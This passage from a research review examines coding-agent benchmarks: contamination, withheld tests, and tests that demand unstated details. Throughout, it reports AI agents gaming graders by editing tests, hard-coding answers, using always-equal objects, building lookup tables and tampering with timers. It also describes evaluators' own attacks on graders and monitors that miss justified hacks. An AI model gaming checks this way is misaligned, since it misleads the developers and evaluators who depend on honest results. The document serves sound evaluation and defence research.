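A model can be familiar with a project without remembering the fix. An experienced Django developer would also work more slowly if someone renamed all of Django's parts, and the newer tasks may come from projects that the models know less well. So the drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points probably reflects both recall of the solutions and ordinary knowledge of the projects. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had people reveal each issue to a model in stages and judge what it could add from memory. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks, but knowing which file to change was enough to count. The share of tasks on which models recalled details of the patch or tests was lower, at more than 18 percent.

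There is also evidence that contamination matters less than it did. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies a task as contaminated if the model appears to have trained on the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. Removing those tasks from the results of leading systems lowered the top ten systems' success rates on tasks of medium difficulty by more than 20 percent of their original value. But the effect shrank from 40 percent for systems from 2023 to 5 percent for those from 2025.

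Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalize better. That is plausible, because a model that can solve almost any task gains little from remembering the answer. However, their method cannot show whether a model used what it had seen. The tasks that remain may also be unusual in other ways, because they are mostly ones whose fixes the maintainers later changed or removed.

Developers can also screen for recall themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of memorization on three SWE-bench benchmarks when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas* compares passing solutions with the reference patches and finds too little similarity to suggest word-for-word copying. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model can remember how a fix works and still write it differently.

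### New tasks and private tasks

The obvious remedy is to use tasks that no model can have seen. Some benchmarks keep adding recent issues, but a recent issue is safe only for models trained before its fix appeared. Other benchmarks have programmers invent tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, and its creators wrote the changes from scratch and never submitted them to the projects. Agents work without internet access, so they should be unable to look up a solution.

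Models can still become familiar with newly written tasks once those tasks are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the originals to 62.5 percent on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops are consistent with the models having become too used to the originals, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The comparison does not include a model from before DeepSWE's release, which would help to separate the two explanations.

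The same work has more specific evidence from Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that it had not been given and that the withheld tests apparently check. Its predecessor did so on one task. When asked separately to list its instructions for a task on writing four-part harmony, the newer model included the exact vocal ranges that the tests check, although the task statement gives none. This could be a good guess, since textbooks contain standard vocal ranges. Guessing less easily explains another team's finding that a related model kept following such a rule after the task's files had changed to contradict it.

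Keeping tasks private protects them for longer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) withholds 76 of its 100 expert-written tasks and compares its tasks with 93 public datasets to catch accidental overlap. OpenAI also favours privately written benchmarks but acknowledges their cost. For public benchmarks, it recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. These measures depend on the developers' cooperation and do not help when the original fix is already public.

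Keeping tasks private doesn't fully protect them, because testing a model through its developer's servers means sending the tasks to that developer. The benchmark's owner has to trust the company not to train on them. Outsiders also cannot inspect private tasks for faulty tests. Researchers found the defects in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks, and similar defects in a private benchmark might have gone unnoticed for years. An owner can reduce this risk by having independent engineers review the private tasks and by publishing each set after retiring it.

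## Why the tests are withheld, and how far this prevents reward hacking

Even an agent that cannot reach the finished fix can pass without doing the work if it can read the tests that will grade it. Evaluators therefore usually keep those tests from the agent until it has finished. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test suite checks the required behaviour on only a sample of cases.
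2. An agent that can see the sample can write code that handles those cases and no others.
3. An agent that cannot see the sample has to aim at the behaviour itself.
4. So a pass on withheld tests is better evidence that the agent did the work.

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Three visible tests cover 2000 (a leap year), 2023 (not one) and 2024 (a leap year). An agent could store these three answers and return "no" for every other year. Its function would pass the visible tests but fail a withheld test on 2028.

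If the fourth test uses 1900, which was not a leap year, the function with the stored answers would pass by luck. A programmer who honestly remembered only the rule about dividing by 4 would pass the three visible tests but fail the fourth. Withheld tests therefore check whether code works on more cases without revealing what its author was trying to do.

Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct and all 60 pass the tests. If the agent can see the tests and 20 of the 40 wrong patches also pass, 75 percent of the passing patches are correct. If withholding the tests cuts the number of wrong patches that pass from 20 to 4, the share rises to 94 percent. How much withholding helps depends on how many wrong patches it stops, which has to be measured.

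### Four ways to arrange the tests

| Arrangement | What the agent can learn from the tests | Hacks that can still raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and editable | Every case and expected result | Changing the tests, or writing code for those cases only |
| Visible but read-only | Every case and expected result | Writing code for those cases only |
| Partly visible | Some cases and expected results | Shortcuts that happen to work on the withheld cases too |
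| Fully withheld | Nothing | Guessing the tests or finding them elsewhere |

An agent that can interfere with the grader may get a pass under any of the four.

Evaluators can protect tests from tampering without locking any files, by restoring the original tests before grading. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding model, describes a grader that discards the agent's changes to any file in the withheld test patch and then applies its own version of those files. An agent that weakens one of those tests has attempted a hack, but the attempt cannot change its grade. *FrogNano* therefore records separately whether a hack was present and whether it could have worked.

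SWE-bench falls between the last two arrangements. The agent can read and run most pass-to-pass tests because they are already in the repository at the base commit. These tests pass on the unfixed code, so the agent gains nothing by hard-coding their expected results. SWE-bench withholds the new fail-to-pass tests.

The simplest way to withhold grading material is to keep it out of the container during the run. In *sudo L7* (2026), the list of grading criteria enters the container only after the agent's turn ends. However, the agent's code is still in the container during grading, and it may be able to read what the agent could not. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, attacked their own graders to look for such gaps. In each of their benchmark's 69 tasks, an agent develops one codebase through 5 to 15 successive requests. For a task about tools for the Go language, they submitted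 a program that opened the file of expected outputs while the grader was running it, and the program passed 62 of 133 cases. They now run the agent's code under an account that cannot read such files.

### Withholding the tests or hiding that they exist

An evaluator can tell an agent that its work will be graded with withheld tests without revealing what they check. This is fair to the agent, since a programmer who submits a pull request also expects someone to check it. It may also discourage hacks, because an agent that knows about the withheld tests has less reason to hard-code answers to the visible ones. But an evaluator who wants to find out how an agent behaves when the visible tests seem to be the only ones must not mention the withheld ones. None of the experiments described below directly compares telling the agent about the withheld tests with not telling it.

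An agent that isn't told about hidden tests may still suspect they exist. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had an automatic reviewer read the runs of a model in training. In 8.8 percent of the runs, the model had reasoned about hidden tests, the grader or how its work would be submitted. In one run, it considered whether to restore a test file it had changed, since the grader might be running its own tests.

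### Tests that contradict the task

It is usually hard to prove that a passing patch is a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, so that the tests contradicted the task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, so that a test might require 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, they added a check that contradicts an existing one.

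Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team kept an alteration only if the reference patch and the empty patch both failed the new tests. They told agents to follow the task description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore ignored part of its instructions, so the pass rate directly measures hacking.

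By default, agents could read and edit the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5, for example, wrapped a Django error code in an object that equals any string, so that it matched two different strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made a function count its own calls so that it could return two different results for the same input.

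Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only raised those scores again and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing code tailored to particular tests or using objects that compare as equal to any value.

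This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, because the models and tasks stayed the same while access to the tests changed. It is weaker evidence for the third, because an agent cannot match an arbitrary wrong answer that it has never seen. Successful cheating therefore had to fall almost to zero when the tests were hidden, whether or not the agents had turned to honest work. The few that still passed mostly seem to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

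Not every pass is clearly a hack. In one conflicting task, from astropy, the altered test requires an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property whose code accesses it. The testing tool only checks that each name appears somewhere in the message, so a message that mentions both would pass, and it might be more helpful than the original. The team's check would not catch this, since the reference patch and the empty patch would both still fail.

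The lower scores with hidden tests are also ambiguous. Some of the drop presumably comes from tasks that agents could no longer solve honestly without the information in the tests. But agents had also cheated on the unaltered tasks when they could see the tests. The team read some of the runs that an AI monitor had flagged on those tasks, and most involved real attempts to cheat. Hiding the tests would also have removed the passes gained that way.

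### When agents could read the scoring code

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in about 30 percent of runs on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but in less than 1 percent of runs on its HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this might be because agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, while HCAST tasks usually do not reveal it. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR also caught models replacing the function that reads the clock to trick the scoring.

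The difference is large, but factors other than the visibility of the scoring code could explain it. Many RE-Bench tasks ask for the best score an agent can get, such as the shortest running time, so the agent can always gain from another trick. On a task with a clear end point, it can stop once it has finished. METR did not run the same tasks with the scoring code hidden, so the comparison suggests that visibility has an effect but does not measure it.

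### Solvable problems with some tests held back

An agent facing an impossible task may resort to tricks that it would not use on an ordinary one. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) therefore used problems that agents can mostly solve honestly. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each with tests and a script to run them. The agent could edit all of these files. They had removed a random 30 percent of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent.

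Outright hacking was rare. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers in 2.1 percent of cases, Codex with GPT-5 in 0.7 percent, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because hard-coding may be the only way to succeed when no honest solution will pass. Hiding a faulty test removes that option, but a correct solution will still fail.

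The withheld tests were poor at detecting hacking. Across the three agents, nine submissions on the sound problems passed every visible test but failed at least one withheld test. The team read all nine and judged only two to be hacks. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three were "heuristic" solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem, for example by always answering 0 when the input is large. Another three heuristic solutions, all from Claude, passed every test, including the withheld ones.

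*Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking. This matters less for grading than for catching cheats, because an honest program that misses a required case is still wrong and should fail. The bigger problem for grading is the three heuristic solutions that passed every test. They passed because the team had drawn the withheld tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps. Withholding part of a suite exposes stored answers, but it does not add the cases that the suite lacks.

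An AI judge, GPT-5, did better on these problems by reading the solutions. On the sound problems, it missed none of the known hacks and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that withheld tests add little to such a judge, but this conclusion probably does not hold for changes in large repositories. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one run, a monitor missed a hack that the agent had justified as "backward compatibility".

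### Tests that combine what the visible ones check separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses withheld tests that differ in kind from the visible ones. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole program, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The withheld tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables or group the rows of one, and a withheld test might check that it can do both in a single query.

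Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the withheld pass rate. All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their withheld scores varied widely. The clearest hack came when Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked them up. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones.

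Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the withheld ones. The search program around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the table. Even if an agent rarely writes a hack, a program that makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score on the visible tests will tend to select the hack.

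Most of the gaps were very different. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the withheld ones, because it had separate code for each feature and the parts did not share information. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate hacking, but they still count the gap as hacking in their results. That use of the word is too broad, because a test that combines three features is harder than a test of one, and an honest but mediocre programmer would also score lower on it.

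A side study in *SpecBench* shows a gap between visible and withheld test scores without any apparent hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a large public test suite rather than *SpecBench*. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3 percent of the withheld ones. The gap arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, and the public suite had never checked for these.

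The gap also grows with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend fits the first premise. A larger program has many more combinations of features to get right, so a handful of tests that may be enough for a one-line fix to Django is not enough for an operating system. Yet the *SpecBench* tasks with the longest reference solutions have no more visible tests on average than those with the shortest.

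### Guessing what the tests will check

One objection to the third premise is that an agent can often guess the withheld tests. In the Django username task, almost anyone who read the issue could predict that the new test would try a name ending in a newline. This usually does no harm, because an agent that prepares for every test it can reasonably imagine has to write code that works in general.

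A program can score well on withheld tests without solving the task if one answer is right most of the time. In a *Multi-step SWE* task about laying out web pages, `display: block` is correct for most elements, so a program that always returned it would get many individual values right. Zeng and colleagues credit an element only if all of its layout values are correct. For a task to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua, they include test programs that must stop with an error, because otherwise an interpreter that ignored every failed check could pass by running each program to the end. Before using withheld tests, an evaluator can try a few such shortcuts on them to see whether any pass.

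### Finding the tests or remembering them

Another objection is that many "withheld" tests are public, so a model may remember them from training even if the network is closed.

Zeng and colleagues faced this problem in tasks that use official test suites, which anyone can download, so they also grade agents on altered versions of the tests. For Ethereum, a system that runs programs on a shared public ledger, they changed the account balances and the limits on how much computation a transaction may use. This changes the correct results, so an agent that has memorized the published answers will fail. In tasks that ask an agent to speed up a library, the grader creates new inputs each time and uses separate inputs to check correctness and speed.

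Using different inputs for the two checks was not enough to prevent reward hacking. In one trial attack on a cryptographic library, the team's code saved each output and returned it whenever the same input was repeated. This code appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input slightly on every timed call.

Evaluators could do the same with tests from pull requests. In the Django task, they could replace "trailingnewline" with another name that ends in a newline, and use the reference patch to confirm that Django should reject it. The new test would catch a patch that rejects only the published string, provided the reference patch handles the new case correctly. It would not catch a model that has memorized the maintainers' fix, because that fix passes any correct test.

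The Qwen Team's review of its training runs also suggests that copying the solution is the more serious problem. Before these runs, the team had removed later commits from the repositories and turned off the network for tasks that did not need it. The reviewer then looked for several kinds of suspicious behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
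| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Reasoning about the grader or hidden tests | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs in which the model tampered with tests or fitted its code to them passed less often than average, while runs in which it retrieved the solution passed more often. The model may have tampered mainly on tasks it was already failing, so the lower pass rate does not prove that tampering was useless. The reviewer also used broad categories. One of its examples of changing the tests is a run in which the model added a test file to reproduce the bug, which is ordinary practice.

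### Fooling the grader without seeing the tests

An agent that can change the test results the grader reports can pass without knowing what the tests check. In a Java task, Zeng and colleagues submitted a fake version of the program that runs the tests. The grader used this version, which reported that every test had passed, and awarded a pass. Withholding the tests does not prevent this, so evaluators have to protect the grader separately.

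### What agents lose without feedback

An agent graded on withheld tests submits once and does not learn whether it succeeded, so it may score low because it lacks feedback that a developer would have had.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much minimal feedback helps. They built 280 chains of 20 successive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent works through each chain building on its own code, and hidden tests check each request. With no feedback, ten models completed 51 percent of chains on average. When agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair their work, the average rose to 59 percent, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. However, the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

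A message like this reveals almost nothing about the tests, so an evaluator can give some feedback and still withhold them. Naming the failing tests helps the agent more. When Cuadron and Gupta tried this on two models, one round worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. But the names also show the agent which tests a hack would have to pass.

The benefit is probably smaller for a benchmark of single changes. The same agents completed about 95 percent of requests taken one at a time, which leaves little room for improvement. Most of the harm in a chain comes from building later work on a mistake nobody has pointed out, which can't happen in a single bug fix.

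Repeated feedback also gives an agent more chances to hack. Zhong and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint with *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly revised code for graphics processors to do better on a visible speed test. The gap between success on that test and success in realistic use grew from 26 points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred.

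Agents can write their own tests, but these are a weak substitute. Cuadron and Gupta found that passing them barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Zeng and colleagues explain that this is because an agent that misreads the specification writes tests with the same misreading. The successful runs they examined used an independent check more often than the unsuccessful ones. In a task on internet encryption, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 built a public conformance tool from files it could reach, ran it, and fixed the bugs it exposed.

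Evaluators can also show the agent some tests and grade it on others. Zeng and colleagues do this in many of their steps, so that agents can check they have understood the request. The visible tests still need to cover the main parts of the work. In the web-page task, only 2 visible tests concerned "floats", elements that text flows around, compared with 22 withheld tests. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but failed the step because it miscalculated the size of floats.

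However, showing the agent more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points. The database task has just 11 withheld tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to only about three tests.

Withholding all the grading tests hinders an agent little when it is fixing a small bug, because it can still run the project's existing tests and reproduce the bug from the issue. An agent that has to build a large program from an empty folder has no existing tests to run, so giving it a set of visible examples is worth the added risk of hacking, as long as it is graded on different tests.

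## When withheld tests require what the task never stated

When hidden tests check for something the task never stated, a correct patch can fail because the agent chose a different function name or error message from the maintainers. Evaluators can avoid this and still hide the tests if the task statement covers everything they check. The rule in *Relic* (2026) is that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." For example, if the statement requires a program to read all valid JSON and mentions no other data format, the grader can fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen but cannot fairly require the program to read YAML.

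### Strict tests and faulty statements

Maintainers usually write tests to confirm one particular fix, so they have no reason to ask whether a different fix would also pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* distinguishes three ways the tests and the task statement can disagree as a result.

An *overly strict test* requires an implementation detail that the task statement leaves open. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reported that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. An agent could make pyreverse read type hints correctly using a function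 with another name, but the import would fail and none of the tests in that file would run.

An *underspecified statement* omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that the agent cannot reasonably infer. OpenAI gives an example from the mathematics library sympy, whose function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. One pull request fixed three issues with this function, and its tests cover all three. The task statement describes only the last issue, that the function misses the root zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed this issue but failed the tests for the other two.

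A *misleading statement* points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from vuls, a security scanner, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions were to keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from surrounding spaces. One withheld test uses an application whose name cannot be read, in a folder called Sample.app, and passes only if the answer is "Sample". Agents that fell back on the folder name and kept it intact reported "Sample.app" and failed. An agent is more likely to fail such a task if it follows the statement closely.

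The line between a strict test and an underspecified statement is not sharp, because evaluators can often fix the same mismatch by changing either the statement or the test. For pylint, they could add the name `get_annotation` to the statement or rewrite the test to check the finished diagram. For sympy, they could add the two missing issues to the statement or drop the tests for them.

### What an agent can fairly be expected to infer

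No task statement lists every requirement. A programmer who adds a function to a large project is expected to follow the style of nearby functions and raise the usual kind of error, so a test may rely on these conventions even if nobody wrote them down.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, ask reviewers to judge whether the tests would pass all the solutions if several capable programmers on the project each solved the problem correctly from the statement, without seeing the tests or the maintainers' patch. A task scores 1 if the tests check what the statement describes and 2 if they add only what a careful reader would infer. It scores 3 if they require one of several valid choices, such as an exact message, and 4 if they depend on how the fix was written.

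One example is a Django task about a date-selection widget that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The withheld test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what it should return. For other invalid dates, the widget already returned whatever the user had submitted, so an agent that followed the existing code would do the same here and fail.

Agents also fail many tests whose requirements they could have worked out, so a failure alone does not show that a test is unfair. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a program in stages, includes a check of 60 failed stages. The first requirement the agent missed was explicit in the current or an earlier specification in 34 stages, followed from those specifications in 12, and followed from the code the agent started with in the other 14.

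Another approach is to look at what agents do. *TestJack* (2026), a tool that audits coding benchmarks, classes a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote the clause that states it. The tool also measures how many models usually omit each requirement. If nearly all of them do, the task statement may not have conveyed it. But an agent may understand an implied requirement and still skip it, because training rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour and many scaffolds include instructions to make minimal changes.

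### How common the problem is

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5 percent had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 18.8 percent had tests for functions the statement never described, and 5.1 percent had other serious flaws.

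The 59.4 percent is a share of the tasks that o3 often failed, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16 percent of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 did not often fail. Flawed tasks are bound to be common among those that a good model fails. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, and a model solves 90 percent of the other 900. It fails 190 tasks, and 53 percent of them are flawed. On the same benchmark, a better model that solves 99 percent of those 900 fails only 109 tasks, and 92 percent of them are flawed.

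OpenAI's July audit covered all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on their statements, tests and attempts by models. Investigator agents then worked inside each flagged task's repository, where they could run tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

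This estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. It also includes some tasks with the opposite fault, tests that check too little. The engineers chose that as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 percent. So, counting only tasks the filter caught, somewhat less than 30 percent of the benchmark has tests that reject correct work.

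Expert review is slow, so Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, apply their scale. The models were given only the task statement and the tests, and a task counted as overspecified if both scored it 3 or 4. On 206 tasks whose status was already fairly clear, the models identified 89 percent of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 sound ones. The tests for those four tasks do require one valid choice among several, such as an exact error message, but agents rarely fail them because nearly all agents happen to make that choice.

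| Audit | Tasks | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% broken, including weak tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 23% overspecified |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 35% overspecified |

The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is the less certain of the last two, because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound and so could not measure false alarms there. The high rate is still striking, since Pro's builders had added lists of requirements and interfaces to the statements to prevent tests from requiring unstated details.

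How often tests require something unstated seems to depend heavily on how the builders write the task statements. For *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) built a program that looks for names, file paths and exact text that tests depend on but statements omit. A third or more of the tasks had such a gap in benchmarks whose statements are release notes or language-model summaries, compared with almost none where the builders had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

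### Effects on scores and rankings

Ding examined 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones in the development of software projects. In 25 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the agent is not told and cannot infer. Build units (pieces of code that are compiled together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar units without one.

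That comparison alone does not prove that the missing names caused the failures, since code that introduces many new names may also be harder to write. But Ding then withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the unit's tests no longer compiled. An agent that chose a different name would therefore almost always fail, even if the rest of its code were correct.

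Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the agents, but it changed scores within individual projects, and the differences favoured agents that reproduced the original names. An agent might reproduce those names by guessing well or by remembering the project from training, and the grade doesn't distinguish between the two.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified by loosening the tests. The 30 best public submissions resolved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88 percent of the others. For 108 flagged tasks, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to accept other reasonable fixes, without seeing any of these patches. Each new version had to fail the unfixed code, pass the reference patch and still pass the patches that had passed before. Under the new tests, 61 percent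 of the failed patches passed.

Weakening a test lets some wrong patches pass. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of those that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. The 61 percent therefore includes an unknown number of patches that should have failed.

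If all these patches counted as correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Ding found that the ranking held, but removed only tests that depended on hidden names and paths. Aggarwal and Hu also loosened tests of exact messages and values, and they call their figures an upper bound. Their leaderboard consists entirely of top submissions, which probably score close enough together for a few tasks to change the order. It is reasonable to trust a large gap between two agents on a benchmark with strict tests, but not a gap of two or three points.

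### Repairing the statements: SWE-Bench Pro V2

The largest published repair turned SWE-Bench Pro into V2. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, though many of these had faults in the grading files rather than the statement. In 141 tasks the main defect was a requirement missing from the statement, and in 15 it was a contradiction between the statement and the tests. Together these 156 tasks make up 21 percent of the original benchmark.

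An early automatic audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised their statements to match the tests. Two later audits looked for remaining defects. In one, an agent compared each statement with the tests and the reference patch without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task in two scaffolds each, and a model read the failed runs to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. The audit of failed runs found 39 apparently faulty tasks that the comparison had missed. Some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a sensible solution and it fails the tests.

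The two audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers, each working in a language they write professionally, spent 404 hours deciding which flags were right. They had to cite the line of the statement or test that supported each decision. Of the flagged tasks, 43 were left unchanged, 68 were repaired and 89 were discarded. A final review of the whole set led to changes in the statements of another 116 tasks.

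The engineers' rule was that a statement must describe the tested behaviour but not how the reference patch achieves it. They did not edit tests to agree with a statement, and they did not rewrite statements to agree with wrong tests. If the fault lay in the tests, they discarded the task. (The one exception was a task whose test gained an extra check.)

Most of the repairs for missing requirements were short, adding an exact value, text, order or function signature. In the vuls task, the new statement specifies that the folder's name should be used without the .app ending. No configuration had solved the task before this change, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it afterwards. The engineers could not repair a task from the company Proton's web applications in this way. Its statement specified that a function receives an `Element` object, but the test passes it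 a `Document`. The engineers considered the test to be at fault, so they removed the task.

The argument for this rule is that tests should stay fixed, because loosening one changes what a pass means. Aggarwal and Hu's forced loosening shows how easily wrong patches can then pass. Adding a sentence to the problem statement does not change the standard for passing. The drawback is that good problems are lost when their tests are bad. Twenty-two tasks with missing requirements were discarded, some because the test checked how the reference patch happened to be written, and stating that in the problem would have given away the solution.

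### Checking a repair from the text alone

Someone who has just read the tests cannot easily judge whether a task statement is clear, so Dan and colleagues gave each revised statement to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. That engineer wrote a solution from the text alone, and they added the revision to the benchmark only if the solution passed the withheld tests. They say they did this for every revised statement, but they describe the procedure only for the flagged tasks, not for the 116 revisions in the final review.

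This *blind re-implementation* is good evidence that the work can be done from the statement, but weaker evidence that every correct solution will pass. If a test still accepts only one of two equally natural choices, a single engineer will make that choice half the time, and the defect will go unnoticed. Two engineers working independently would both make it only a quarter of the time, but the work would cost twice as much.

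Some evidence suggests that the revisions worked. Dan and colleagues compared results on 27 tasks before and after their statements were revised. Every configuration had failed 18 of these tasks on the old benchmark, and all the leading systems now solve 15. But a revised statement can also make a task too easy, and blind re-implementation cannot detect this, because an engineer given a statement that contains the whole solution will pass easily.

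Cuadron and Gupta relied on reviewers instead. Three models from different developers read each specification together with the starting code and the withheld tests, but not the reference patch. They had to agree that a competent engineer would learn everything the tests require without being told how to write the code. A reviewer who reads the tests line by line can notice an unstated requirement that an engineer might satisfy by luck. But the reviewers know what the tests check, as did the people who wrote the specifications, so a vague sentence may look clearer to them than it is.

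This method has the advantage of keeping very hard tasks. Of the 4,404 specifications in the benchmark, 575 had never led to a solution in blind attempts, yet all three reviewers judged them adequate. Cuadron and Gupta call such tasks "hard but fair". Requiring a successful blind attempt would have removed all of them. Some may well be unfair in a way the reviewers missed, and the only convincing proof that a task is fair would be a solution.

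### Repairing the tests instead

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of less widely used programming languages, takes the opposite approach to V2 and repairs tests. One task asked the agent to make a setting accept text in the form used by the language Elixir as well as the form used by the older language Erlang. In three attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote patches that accepted the new form and kept the old one, as the statement asked, but all three failed a test involving the old form. All three patches passed after the repair. The new tests still require the program to preserve the Elixir text exactly.

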